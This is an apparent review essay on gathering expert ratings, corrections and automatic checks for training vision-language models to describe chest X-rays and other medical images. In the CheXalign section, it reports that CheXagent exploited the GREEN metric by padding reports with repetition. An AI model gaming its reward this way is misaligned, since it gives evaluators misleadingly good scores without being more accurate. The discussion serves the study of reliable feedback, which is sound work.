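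It is safer to show raters the image alone, have them record what they see, and only then reveal the two descriptions. A radiologist who has just written "left angle blunted, lungs clear" would have to contradict their own note to choose the pneumonia description. The extra step may add little time. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool, and making them commit to a provisional reading before they saw the AI's findings did not lengthen the task. Comparing two full descriptions is a different task, so the timing result might not apply.

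Raters should not see one another's answers either, because a rater who defers to a colleague adds little to the colleague's vote. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching a correct final decision if that opinion came from AI rather than from a colleague.

Raters who cannot see each other's votes are still not independent if they all start from the same suggestion. For *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark of errors in medical reasoning, pairs of physicians judged whether each step contained an error, without seeing each other's answers, and agreed on 84.7% of the steps. But both physicians started with the same machine-proposed labels, which stood unless they changed them, so some of their agreement may come from accepting the same labels.

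### What a panel can correct

Suppose a specialist notices the false description 70% of the time and otherwise leans towards the confident one as strongly as a lay rater does. The specialist then errs with probability $0.3 \times 0.8$, or 0.24. If three such experts err independently, the chance that at least two are wrong is

$$3(0.24)^2(0.76) + (0.24)^3 \approx 0.145$$

so the panel is wrong about 14.5% of the time.

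Experts who trained on the same textbooks and look at the same file are unlikely to make independent errors. Suppose instead that every expert misreads the same 10% of cases, perhaps because the diaphragm hides the fluid on a frontal view. If each expert's overall error rate is still 24%, each misreads 15.6% of the other cases. The panel of three is then wrong about 16% of the time, and adding more experts can't bring its error rate below 10%.

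| | Independent errors | A tenth of cases fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One expert is wrong | 24% | 24% |
| Majority of three is wrong | 14.5% | 15.9% |
| Majority of nine is wrong | 4.2% | 10.6% |
| Three experts all agree | 45% | 65% |
| A unanimous verdict of three is wrong | 3.1% | 16.0% |
| A 2–1 verdict is wrong | 24% | 15.6% |

On a panel of three, shared errors hardly change the overall error rate, but the experts agree more often and their unanimous verdicts are wrong five times as often. Keeping only the unanimous cases, a natural way to clean a dataset, would improve accuracy a great deal if errors were independent but not at all if they were shared. With independent errors, a 2–1 verdict is no more reliable than one expert's opinion, because two equally good experts who disagree cancel each other out and leave a single vote.

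Adjudication, in which a further expert settles the split votes, has the same weakness. If the errors were independent, an adjudicator who had more time and a side view, and who erred on 10% of the split cases, would cut the panel's error rate from 14.5% to about 7%. With the shared errors, the rate would fall only from 15.9% to about 14%, because the adjudicator never receives the cases on which everyone agreed and was wrong. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* makes the same point about retinal photographs, where arbitration can correct an AI system's error only if the human readers don't share it. Sending the adjudicator a random sample of unanimous cases, each with a CT scan or the patient's later diagnosis, would at least show how common shared errors are.

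### How far experts agree

RadPref is the best-documented set of radiologists' preferences between reports. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *CRIMSON* to test automatic report metrics. It has 100 chest X-ray cases, each with a radiologist's reference report and two candidate reports. Three cardiothoracic radiologists rated every candidate from 1, for "completely wrong or clinically dangerous", to 5, for clinically equivalent to the reference. They also listed each candidate's errors and their severity.

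Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *RadMatch*, used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the three radiologists agreed. Tau is 1 if two people put all the reports in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The average tau between pairs of radiologists was 0.89 for the total number of errors in each report and 0.77 for the number of clinically significant errors. If there were no ties, 0.77 would mean that two radiologists put nearly 90% of pairs of reports in the same order.

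Body CT reports are longer, and agreement on them was much lower. Corbière and colleagues made 300 altered versions of 100 CT reports and planted up to seven errors in each. Two of four radiologists read each version without knowing which errors were planted. Their agreement was 0.69 on all errors and only 0.40 on significant ones. They also ranked the three versions of each report by faithfulness to the original, which is the task closest to preference training, and their agreement was 0.65. In 32 readings of versions without planted errors, they marked only three errors, none of them significant.

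These radiologists were comparing two texts, using the reference report as an answer key. Raters who have only the image will probably agree less. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* cites a study in which readers agreed on 73% of scores for prostate scans, with 89% agreement on positive cases and 66% on negative ones. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a concordance rate of 75.3% for pathologists reading breast biopsies, which fell to 48% for borderline abnormal cells.

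RadPref is a poor training set for another reason. According to Corbière and colleagues, every pair in the released data compares a MedGemma report with one written by a GPT model. A reward model trained on the ratings could learn to recognise the two systems' styles, much as earlier reward models matched human choices without seeing the images.

The rate at which experts disagree doesn't show how often they are wrong. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the HealthBench cases. Two physicians who each erred independently 13% of the time would disagree at about that rate. Two of the experts with shared errors in the table would disagree nearly as often, though each is wrong 24% of the time.

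### What a split vote should teach the model

A developer who records only the majority's choice treats a 2–1 vote as if it were unanimous. The training loss can use a probability instead. With $q$ for the estimated probability that description $y_1$ is the better one, and $P$ for the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives it, the loss is

$$-q\log P - (1-q)\log(1-P)$$

For the independent experts in the table, $q$ is 0.76 after a 2–1 vote and 0.97 after a unanimous one. The best-fitting score gaps are 1.15 and about 3.5, so a split vote still affects the model, but much less than a unanimous one. The developer has to estimate $q$ from cases with a known answer, because an estimate from the votes alone would be too high whenever the experts share errors.

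In HealthBench, missing context or an ambiguous question multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. So when raters split, a developer should try supplying the patient's age, the reason for the X-ray and any other views before concluding that the case is inherently uncertain. This won't remove most of the disagreement, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

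Excluding outlying raters would help even less. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points, and differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Most of the variation came from particular combinations of physician and case, which the researchers could not predict from the wording, the topic or the specialty.

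Some disagreements between raters arise because one question combines two judgements. Corbière and colleagues intended all their planted errors to be clinically significant, but their radiologists judged 71% of the false findings they marked to be insignificant. The radiologists disagreed more about which errors mattered than about which errors existed. An overall preference depends on both judgements, so one radiologist might prefer a report with a trivial false finding to one that misses an effusion, while a colleague prefers the reverse. If the developer asks separately whether each finding is present and whether it would change the patient's care, they can use a firm label for the first answer and a softer one for the second.

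### Correcting the words instead of ranking them

A rater who knows what is wrong with a description can correct it, which tells the developer much more than choosing between descriptions does. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had an open model called Muffin answer about 1,400 prompts about everyday photographs, and asked annotators to rewrite the parts of its answers that the photographs didn't support. In one example, the annotator corrected the time in a description of a clock tower from 11:50 to 15:26, along with the number of clock faces and the colours of the flags. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Wrong objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, wrong positions for 20% and wrong numbers for 17%.

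Yu and colleagues divide the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer into three parts: what people really prefer, superficial features that happen to go with it, and random variation in wording. When people choose between two separately written answers, all three are mixed together. A correction changes the fact but keeps the rest of the sentence, which removes most of the superficial and random differences. If a radiologist changes "both costophrenic angles are sharp" to "the left costophrenic angle is blunted", both versions sound equally sure, so a model can't learn from the pair that people prefer confident answers.

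Training uses direct preference optimisation, with the corrected answer as the preferred one and the original as the rejected one. Yu and colleagues give the corrected segments extra weight. With $U$ for the unchanged tokens in an answer, $C$ for the corrected ones and $p_i$ for the probability the model gives to token $i$, they replace the usual log-probability of the answer with

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i \in U}\log p_i + \gamma\sum_{i \in C}\log p_i\right], \qquad N = |U| + \gamma|C|$$

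They set $\gamma$ to 5, so five corrected tokens in a 40-token description carry 42% of the weight instead of 12.5%. Dividing by $N$ prevents longer answers from scoring higher just for being long.

Overlooked errors also do less harm in corrections than in rankings. A rater who misses a false finding when ranking two descriptions may reward it. If the rater is instead correcting one description, the missed finding appears in the same words in both versions and their contributions largely cancel out, so the model learns little about them. Corrections are dangerous when a rater replaces a true finding with a false one, because training then concentrates on the mistake. A lay rater correcting the effusion description would need a "cannot judge" button as much as one ranking it.

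People then marked the hallucinations in the model's answers to 146 test prompts.

| Version of Muffin | Answers with a false object | Answers with any hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.6% | 74.7% |
| Further training on short visual questions only | 34.3% | 65.1% |
| Corrections, ordinary loss | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| Corrections, weighted loss | 21.9% | 55.5% |

The headline 34.8% reduction in hallucination covers only false objects. Across all kinds of hallucination, the relative reduction was 26%, and more than half the answers still contained at least one. Further training on human-written answers to short questions, with no corrections, produced half of the overall drop but did not reduce false objects. The weighted loss added only two percentage points, or about three answers in 146, so the corrections seem to matter more than the weighting.

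Yu and colleagues also report that 200 corrections reduced hallucination about as much as roughly 2,000 rankings from the LLaVA-RLHF project. Those rankings may have been at a disadvantage because they compared answers from a different model. The corrections also didn't remove every shortcut in the text, since Li's text-only reward model could still usually pick out the corrected answer.

### Rewarding parts of a description

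A single reward for a whole description can teach a model to say less. In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 everyday photographs, each labelled for the presence or absence of 160 kinds of object. They scored its descriptions on a combination of accuracy and coverage. GRPO training with one reward per description lowered the score from 64.2 to 51.4 because the model named fewer of the objects present. Rewarding each clause separately raised the score to 78.7. A clause lost points for naming an absent object, gained them for naming a new one that was present, and lost a little for naming none. Training therefore no longer penalised correct clauses for an invented object elsewhere in the description.

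The same problem appears in medical reports, where one word, such as "left", can make a sentence right or wrong. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues compared three trained models on the same correct chest X-ray reports and recorded which model gave the medical words the largest reward. The model trained with ordinary direct preference optimisation did so for 14% of the reports. The model trained with their method, which rewards only the words that differ between the preferred and rejected answers, did so for 59%. They also found that when a specialist's report is the preferred answer, the model can learn to copy its shorter, more structured style without becoming more accurate. Making minimal corrections to the model's own text avoids this. But when the reward falls on so few words, training needs a strong restraint on the rest. Without the penalty for drifting from the original model,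 their score for X-ray reports fell by 22 points.

Software can speed up correction. Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TLDR*, trained a reward model to judge every token of a caption, using errors that a language model had inserted into correct captions. Three annotators took an average of 32.8 seconds to correct a caption when the reward model highlighted suspect words, and 110.7 seconds when it did not. The researchers did not compare the quality of the corrections. The reward model had a false negative rate of roughly 10% for sentences, and annotators who check only the highlighted words would miss the same errors. Highlights in a description of an X-ray could mislead an expert in the same way as a false AI finding.

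### Corrections that add what the image doesn't show

An expert's correction can be true and still teach a model to invent things. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied software that drafts medical notes from recorded consultations. They estimate that, in a collection of 30,000 consultations, more than 45% of the notes clinicians edited contained at least one addition that the software's input did not support. The clinician may have seen a new lab result or spoken to the family. A model trained to produce the edited note from the original input doesn't have that information, so it can only learn to make up plausible details.

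They tested this on hospital discharge summaries, with simulated edits based on summaries that clinicians had written. Training on the raw edits brought the model's summaries closer to the clinicians' but added more unsupported content. Filtering out edits that were unsupported or reflected personal style kept much of the benefit and largely avoided the harm. A radiologist who changes "small effusion" to "new small effusion" after looking at last month's X-ray creates the same problem, so the correction form should ask what each change is based on. A second check would also help, because a corrected answer can retain the old hallucination or introduce another (*Beyond Seeing*).

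### What expert feedback costs

Specialists already judge AI output on a large scale. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians on HealthBench, although they evaluated text rather than choosing between descriptions of images. Makers of medical note-taking software collect the corrections clinicians make during ordinary use. Neither example shows how many specialists rate image descriptions for preference training.

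The time experts need varies greatly with the task. Nurse practitioners checking the simulated edits for Jeong and colleagues spent 22.5 hours on 75 judgements, or 18 minutes per judgement, because each one involved long hospital summaries. A choice between two short X-ray descriptions might take two minutes. The table assumes a fee of $200 an hour and five minutes per correction.

| Plan | Hours | Cost |
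|---|---|---|
| 10,000 comparisons, three radiologists, 2 minutes each | 1,000 | $200,000 |
| The same, with a third radiologist only after a split | 790 | $158,000 |
| 10,000 comparisons, three radiologists, 18 minutes each | 9,000 | $1.8 million |
| 1,400 corrections, one radiologist | 117 | $23,000 |

On a panel of three radiologists, calling in the third only when the first two disagree saves a fifth of the cost. It never changes the majority, because two matching votes already decide it. Experts are far more expensive than crowdworkers, who made LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000 comparisons for $3,000. But a set of corrections as large as RLHF-V's would take one radiologist about three working weeks.

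The objection that there aren't enough experts holds only if most images need one. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a figure of just over 5% for the share of ChatGPT messages about health. If the same share of uploaded images were medical, and other specialist fields accounted for another 5%, then 1,000 of every 10,000 comparisons would go to specialists. If three experts each spent two minutes on every one of these comparisons, they would need 100 hours in total. The real share could be well above 10%, since people may upload a photo of a rash more readily than describe it, or well below, since many medical images show pill bottles or printed results that anyone can read. Even at 30%, the total would be 300 hours.

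The objection is stronger for a product that reads only X-rays or slides, where nearly every comparison needs a specialist and hard cases take far longer than two minutes. The developer of such a product can have experts identify the kinds of error a model makes, then produce training examples in bulk. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* took this approach. Its reviewers found that earlier training methods had reduced severe misreadings of images but increased minor ones. The team sorted the recurring misreadings into four types and built preference pairs to target them, which improved accuracy on medical questions by 3.6% over the best existing method. They made the pairs by altering answers already known to be right, so the method still depends on specialists having described the images first.

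## Checking descriptions against reports and the image itself

MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from an American hospital, pairs hundreds of thousands of chest X-rays with the reports that radiologists wrote for the patients' care. A developer can use such a report as a reference report, judging a model's description against it without hiring a new rater. Grounding checks test the description against the image itself, a marked part of it, or an altered copy. Neither approach depends on how professional a description sounds to a layperson, but both miss some false statements, and a model trained on the results can learn to produce more of them.

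### Training on a comparison with the radiologist's report

In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned existing reports into preference data without asking radiologists for ratings. They took 80,000 examples from MIMIC-CXR and had CheXagent, an open vision-language model for chest X-rays, write four reports for each. An automatic metric scored each report against the radiologist's. The highest-scoring report became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. The researchers dropped the 1.6% of examples in which all four reports had the same score. They then trained CheXagent on the pairs, using direct preference optimisation and four related methods.

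Their main metric was GREEN, which Ostmeier and colleagues introduced in 2024. A language model reads both reports, without the image, and lists the findings that match and the errors. The score is

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{clinically significant errors}}$$

or 0 if nothing matches. Suppose the radiologist wrote, "Small left pleural effusion. The lungs are clear." The effusion description matches both findings and scores 1. The pneumonia description matches neither and scores 0, however much it sounds like a specialist's work.

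CheXagent learned to exploit the GREEN metric. When the researchers picked the training settings with the highest GREEN score, direct preference optimisation lengthened the average report from 55.8 words to 140.2, although the radiologists' reports averaged 58.4. Most of the extra text was repetition. In the training pairs, the preferred reports were only 6.9% longer than the rejected ones. GREEN may reward repetition because a true finding stated twice can count as two matches. A report with two matches and two errors scores 0.5, or 0.67 if each match counts twice.

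To counter this, Hein and colleagues defined a length-controlled score:

$$\text{LC-GREEN} = \frac{\text{GREEN}}{\max\left(\dfrac{\text{words in the model's report}}{\text{words in the reference report}},\ 1\right)}$$

Under the length-controlled GREEN score, a report twice as long as the radiologist's loses half its score, but a short report gets no bonus. The researchers used this score only to choose training settings. Remaking the preference pairs would have taken too much computing power, so the original incentive to repeat stayed in the data. With the new settings, reports averaged 68.7 words. On new X-rays, the average GREEN score rose from 0.249 to 0.325 and the length-controlled score from 0.218 to 0.263.

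A model trained on preference pairs chosen with GREEN should score well on GREEN, so Hein and colleagues also used CheXbert, a program that extracts 14 labels, such as pleural effusion, from each report. They compared the labels using F1, which penalizes both missed and invented findings. Training with GREEN raised CheXagent's average F1 from 47.9 to 51.4 out of 100. Training instead with BERTScore, a general measure of text similarity not designed for medicine, raised it to 53.7. The researchers suggest that the model had exploited GREEN more than BERTScore. For CheXagent-2, a stronger model, GREEN raised the average only from 55.1 to 56.4, and BERTScore didn't raise it at all.

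A radiologist reviewed the reports for only three cases. In the published example, the trained CheXagent-2 reported small effusions on both sides that the original model had missed. It also described the heart as "enlarged but stable", although it had no earlier X-ray to compare with.

### When the report is a poor answer key

Radiologists can describe the same findings in different ways, and the difference can change a model's score. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 rewrite reference reports in 12 styles without changing their medical meaning. One style condensed the normal findings, and another grouped small anatomical structures into larger ones. Radiologists compared 480 rewritten reports with the originals and found that only six had a difference that might change a patient's care.

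In one case, CheXagent missed a granuloma, a small nodule usually left by old inflammation, but correctly described the lining of the lungs as otherwise normal. Against the original report it scored 0.833 on GREEN, consistent with five matches and one significant error. Against a condensed report that summarised the normal findings, GREEN counted no matches and the score fell to 0. Rewording the reports can also reverse a comparison between models. On MIMIC-CXR, the model Libra beat CheXOne on RadCliQ, another common metric. After the reports were rewritten in 12 styles, CheXOne scored better in six, Libra scored better in two, and they tied in four.

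*CheXalign* partly avoids this problem because all four reports on an X-ray are compared with the same reference. But a report that shares the habits of the radiologist who wrote the reference still has an advantage, so the model probably learns a hospital's style along with its findings. CRIMSON, a metric that ignores normal findings, was the most stable in Jeong and colleagues' tests, although its scores still changed when a rewrite left out minor findings or moved them to another section.

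Some statements in a reference report are true but have no basis in the image. During an ultrasound, the operator moves a probe over the body and sees much more than the few still images the hospital keeps. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Report Imitation*, asked a radiologist to compare individual statements from ultrasound reports with the saved images. The images did not support 25.2% of the assessable statements. A model trained to match those statements learns to guess what the operator saw. Chest X-ray reports probably contain fewer such statements, but they can still say, for example, "the effusion is new", which a single image cannot show.

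A radiologist can also miss something. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparing two reports can't reveal a finding that both omit. The effect on the training signal may be even worse. If the radiologist overlooked the effusion and a model correctly reported it, GREEN would count that as an error because the finding isn't in the reference.

### Checking one claim at a time

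A score for a whole description doesn't show which statements are wrong. In the X-ray example, the false sentence "Both costophrenic angles are sharp" contains a true claim about the right angle and a false one about the left. Splitting the description into single claims lets a developer label each one using a reference report or the image.

*Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's report with the reference report. A program extracts the findings from both, notes whether each is present or absent, and pairs those with similar meanings. It then lists which findings the model got right, invented, missed, or wrongly marked as present or absent. GPT-4o uses the lists to correct the facts in the model's report while keeping its wording. The original and corrected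 reports form a preference pair, much like the pairs built from human corrections in *RLHF-V*.

Before this training, the RADAR model had an F1 score of 0.627 on CheXbert's labels. Training it on reports corrected with the lists raised the score to 0.645, but training without the lists lowered it to 0.615, apparently because GPT-4o made poor corrections on its own. The full method, which also uses other training data, reached 0.654. Using the radiologist's report itself as the preferred answer moved RADAR's wording slightly closer to the radiologists', but its F1 score was only about 0.64.

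Yang and colleagues checked claims from the ultrasound reports against the images. Two AI verifiers independently labelled each claim as visible, partly visible, unsupported or unsuitable for scoring, and recorded which image supported it. A third settled disagreements. The model was expected to state outright only the fully visible claims.

The verifiers' decisions to keep or reject a claim matched the radiologist's on 78.9% of 301 claims, with an F1 of 84.8%. If the radiologist found about a quarter of those claims unsupported, a verifier that accepted everything would score about as well, with an accuracy of about 75% and an F1 of about 86%. The filter may therefore have removed much less unsupported text than one would expect from the 78.9% agreement.

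The trained model still did better than one trained on raw reports. A radiologist who didn't know which model had written which report gave it an average of 3.57 out of 5 over 30 cases, and gave the other 2.73. Filtering the reports probably contributed less to this than training on questions about what each image showed. On Yang and colleagues' own automatic score, filtering added less than 2 points out of 100, and the questions added about 8 more.

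A claim is even easier to check when it is tied to a marked region, because the checker only has to decide, for example, whether the left corner of the lung looks rounded. *MuSciClaims* (Lal, Kashi and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that this also helps AI checkers. The researchers asked models whether a scientific figure with several panels supported a claim. The models did better when told which panel was relevant, and better still when shown only that panel.

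Finding the panel was harder. The best of four models included most of the relevant panels, but 38% of those it picked were irrelevant. Having to pick panels first lowered GPT-4o's F1 on the main task from 0.56 to 0.47 and didn't help the other models. A region check on X-rays could therefore fail because the model marked the wrong place, even if it would have recognised a blunted angle in the right place.

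A mark in the right place doesn't make the claim true either, because a model can point to the left angle and wrongly call it sharp. Claims of absence are awkward to mark, since "no consolidation" applies to all of both lungs. Checking claims also covers only what a description contains, so the developer has to score omissions separately.

### Changing the image

Asking a model to describe an X-ray and then repeating the request with the image removed, blurred or swapped for another patient's shows how much the description depends on the image. Write $m$ for the real image, $m'$ for the altered one and $q$ for the question. If $\pi$ is the probability that the model makes a claim $c$, one measure of the claim's dependence on the image is

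$$D(c) = \log \pi(c \mid m, q) - \log \pi(c \mid m', q)$$

A value near zero means the model would have made the claim about equally often without the real image. This exposes reports like the ones GPT-5 wrote about missing X-rays. The developer should also run the model several times on the unaltered image to account for variation between runs.

A high $D$ doesn't mean the claim is true. Suppose a model mistakes overlapping blood vessels for consolidation. It might mention pneumonia 30% of the time with the real X-ray and 5% of the time with a blank one, which makes $D$ equal to $\ln 6$, or 1.79. If it mentions the effusion 20% of the time with the X-ray and 10% without it, $D$ is only 0.69. The false claim depends more on the image than the true one does, because it comes from misreading something in the image.

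A low value also does not mean that a claim is false. Most X-rays show a heart of normal size, so a model can correctly report one without using the image. The result depends on how the image is altered. Blurring should hide a slightly blunted angle but leave the outline of the heart visible. If another patient's X-ray replaces the original, it may show the same finding. An alteration may change the model's answer just because it makes the image look strange.

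*M2-Verify* shows why the test is worth running on each model. In its medical section, models judge whether a figure and its caption support a claim. When the researchers removed the figures, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 56.5%, but the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller open model, fell only from 71.3% to 71.0%. The benchmark's designers had already discarded claims that another model could verify from the caption alone. Qwen may have relied on the captions anyway or recognised the false claims by their wording. Removing general science figures lowered Qwen's accuracy from 70.4% to 53.2%, so a result for one type of image may not apply to another.

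A developer can also build image swaps into training. For each wrong report, Hu and colleagues searched the training data for a similar X-ray that the report would fit. Call the original X-ray $x_1$ and its corrected report $y_1$, and call the retrieved X-ray $x_2$ and the wrong report $y_2$. Training prefers $y_1$ for the first X-ray and $y_2$ for the second. With $h_1$ for the gap in implicit reward between $y_1$ and $y_2$ on the first X-ray, and $h_2$ for the same gap on the second, the loss is

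$$-\log\sigma(h_1) - \log\sigma(-h_2)$$

This stops the model from lowering its loss by preferring a style. If the reward does not depend on the images, the two gaps are equal, and the lowest possible loss is about 1.39, reached when both gaps are zero. Only a model that distinguishes the X-rays can get below that.

With R2GenGPT, a simpler model than RADAR, ordinary direct preference optimisation on the corrected reports raised F1 for CheXbert's labels from 0.389 to 0.420, and adding the swaps raised it to 0.437. The method needs an X-ray whose own report agrees with the wrong report on every finding. Common mistakes are easy to match, but the researchers had to leave out cases where the search found no match. The method also depends on the second radiologist reporting everything, since an overlooked effusion would teach the model that a blunted angle is normal.

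### Comparing several descriptions

When models disagree about an image, readers who can't check it get a warning that doesn't depend on the tone of the descriptions. Chen and colleagues studied this with blind and low-vision people, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to describe each image three times. Participants saw a single description, a list of all nine, or a version that merged the nine into one text. The merged version used wording such as "marble or glass or wood" and included a summary of where the models agreed and disagreed. The nine test images included graphs, a map and a medicine container, but no scans.

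| | One description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False claims correctly flagged, total | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Unverifiable claims correctly flagged, total | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Sound claims wrongly flagged, total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

People's flags were mistaken less often with the combined version. But the nearly fivefold increase in flags overstates how much better people became at noticing errors, because nine descriptions contain more false claims than one. The study doesn't report the total number of false claims, so nobody can calculate a detection rate.

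Inconsistency was the reason for 112 of the 118 flags on the combined version, so the method can fail when models disagree about something true or agree on something false. One participant doubted a correct statement about Romania on the map because only some of the models had mentioned it. Another felt "pretty secure" about anything the models agreed on. If eight of nine descriptions of the X-ray call both angles sharp and one correctly mentions a blunted left angle, the correct description looks like the mistake. Running one model several times can reveal its guesses, which tend to vary, but not a misreading it makes every time. Different models may also share a misreading, especially if they learned from the same images.

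An untrained rater who finds a disagreement may do best to press "cannot judge" and send the X-ray to a radiologist.

### AI judges

Developers can also show the image and the descriptions to another vision-language model and ask which description is better. In *Med-RewardBench*, 32 models chose between two answers to each of 1,026 questions about medical images. OpenAI's o1 agreed with the general practitioners most often, 68.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Five models built for medicine agreed only 51–58% of the time. The questions were harder than usual because the designers kept only those that at least three of five small models had answered incorrectly. The 32 models date from 2023 to 2025, so current models may do much better.

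*MuSciClaims* found a consistent bias towards accepting claims, which would skew the training data, whereas random mistakes by a judge would add only noise. A third of its 1,515 claims match their figure, a third contradict it, and a third concern a different figure. The contradictory claims often differ from true ones by only a word or two, such as "low" for "high". GPT-4o recognised 93% of the supported claims but labelled only 23% of the contradictory ones correctly. Its other results imply that it accepted at least two thirds of the contradictory claims as supported. OpenAI's o3, which tied for the best overall result, labelled 61% of them correctly. In the earlier calculation, raters had to detect more than 37.5% of false descriptions to push a model towards the truth, a threshold that o3 would have passed but GPT-4o probably would not have.

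An overall score can hide this weakness. In *M2-Verify*, the open model InternVL3-8B scored 76.8% on medical claims, ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 71.3%. But on claims that the designers had made false, InternVL3 averaged only 37.5% over seven kinds of change, while Qwen averaged 72.5%. InternVL3 apparently gained its lead by accepting most claims, true or false. A developer who chose a judge by overall accuracy would therefore pick InternVL3, even though it misses more of the false claims.

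Even Qwen detected only 61.6% of the false claims that moved a finding to a neighbouring part of the body, compared with 85.8% of those that swapped normal for abnormal. It detected 83.3% of changes such as "suspicious for" to "diagnostic of", but all six models' scores on that test are multiples of one sixth, so the test may have included as few as six claims. The answer key is uncertain, because two experts who judged the medical claims without seeing the official labels agreed only 65.4% of the time.

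### Scoring an X-ray report without a reference

RadRef breaks the judge's task into small questions. Schwartz and colleagues start with a fixed list of 69 chest findings and ask MedGemma two opposite questions about each: whether the finding is present and whether the chest is free of it. If $p$ and $a$ are the probabilities of a "yes" to each question, the estimated probability that the finding is present is

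$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + 1 - a)$$

A model that tends to say yes to everything gets an estimate near one half rather than a confidently wrong one. A second model writes five descriptions of the X-ray without being asked about particular findings. If the share of descriptions that mention a finding is higher than $I$, RadRef uses that share instead.

GPT-4o-mini then reads the report under test and marks each finding as asserted, denied or not mentioned. With $\hat{I}$ for the final estimate, the report earns

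$$s = \begin{cases} \hat{I} - \tfrac{3}{4} & \text{for asserting the finding} \\ \tfrac{1}{4} - \hat{I} & \text{for denying it} \\ 0 & \text{for not mentioning it} \end{cases}$$

RadRef adds these up, giving more weight to findings relevant to why the patient had the X-ray and to estimates far from one half. It then divides the total by the maximum credit available for that X-ray, so omissions lower the score.

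Suppose the estimate is 0.9 for the effusion and 0.1 for consolidation. Before weighting, the effusion description gains 0.15 for asserting the effusion and 0.15 for denying consolidation. The pneumonia description loses 0.65 for asserting consolidation, and another 0.65 if GPT-4o-mini treats "sharp" angles as a denial of effusion. Hedged and confident wording get the same score, because RadRef treats a hedged finding as present. This avoids penalizing an honest "may", but it also leaves "diagnostic of" unpenalized when the evidence is weak.

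The score works less well for subtle findings. If the estimate for the effusion is only 0.6, asserting it lowers the score by 0.15, while leaving it out does not change it. A model trained on this score would learn to leave out true findings whenever MedGemma's estimates for them were uncertain.

Schwartz and colleagues first tested RadRef on 50 X-rays, each with four reports that six radiologists had checked for errors. When RadRef gave two reports on the same X-ray different scores, its ranking matched the radiologists' error counts 73.1% of the time. The figure for GREEN, which uses a reference report, was 73.9%. But RadRef gave different scores to only 61.8% of the pairs, and the reports came from other patients' files rather than from current models.

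A second test used 100 X-rays, each with one report written by a radiologist and one by a model. Two radiologists annotated them independently. For how much each report left out, Kendall's tau was 0.295 between RadRef and the radiologists and 0.386 between the two radiologists. Without ties, these figures would mean agreement on about 65% and 69% of pairs. RadRef is therefore not far behind a second radiologist at ranking omissions, partly because radiologists themselves agree so little.

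### Errors that get through

The table applies the checks to errors a model might make on the example X-ray. "Sometimes" usually means the result depends on whether another model can read the image.

| Error | Reference report | Claim check on the image | Removing or swapping the image | Several descriptions | RadRef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses pneumonia without using the X-ray | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
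| Mistakes blood vessels for pneumonia | Yes | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Leaves out the effusion | Yes, if the radiologist reported it | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Puts the effusion on the wrong side | Yes | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Apparently not |
| Calls the effusion "new" | Not if the report does too | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Leaves out an effusion that the radiologist and other models also miss | No | No | No | No | No |

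Comparing a description with a reference report catches the most errors when the radiologist was right. A claim check can then remove statements the image can't support, such as calling a finding "new". Swapping the image is most useful when there is no report, because it exposes guesses without needing a second model that can read X-rays.

If everyone overlooks an effusion, a description that omits it passes every check, while one that mentions it would lose marks against the reference report, differ from the other descriptions and score badly on RadRef. Finding such errors requires evidence from outside the X-ray, as it does when a panel of experts all make the same mistake.
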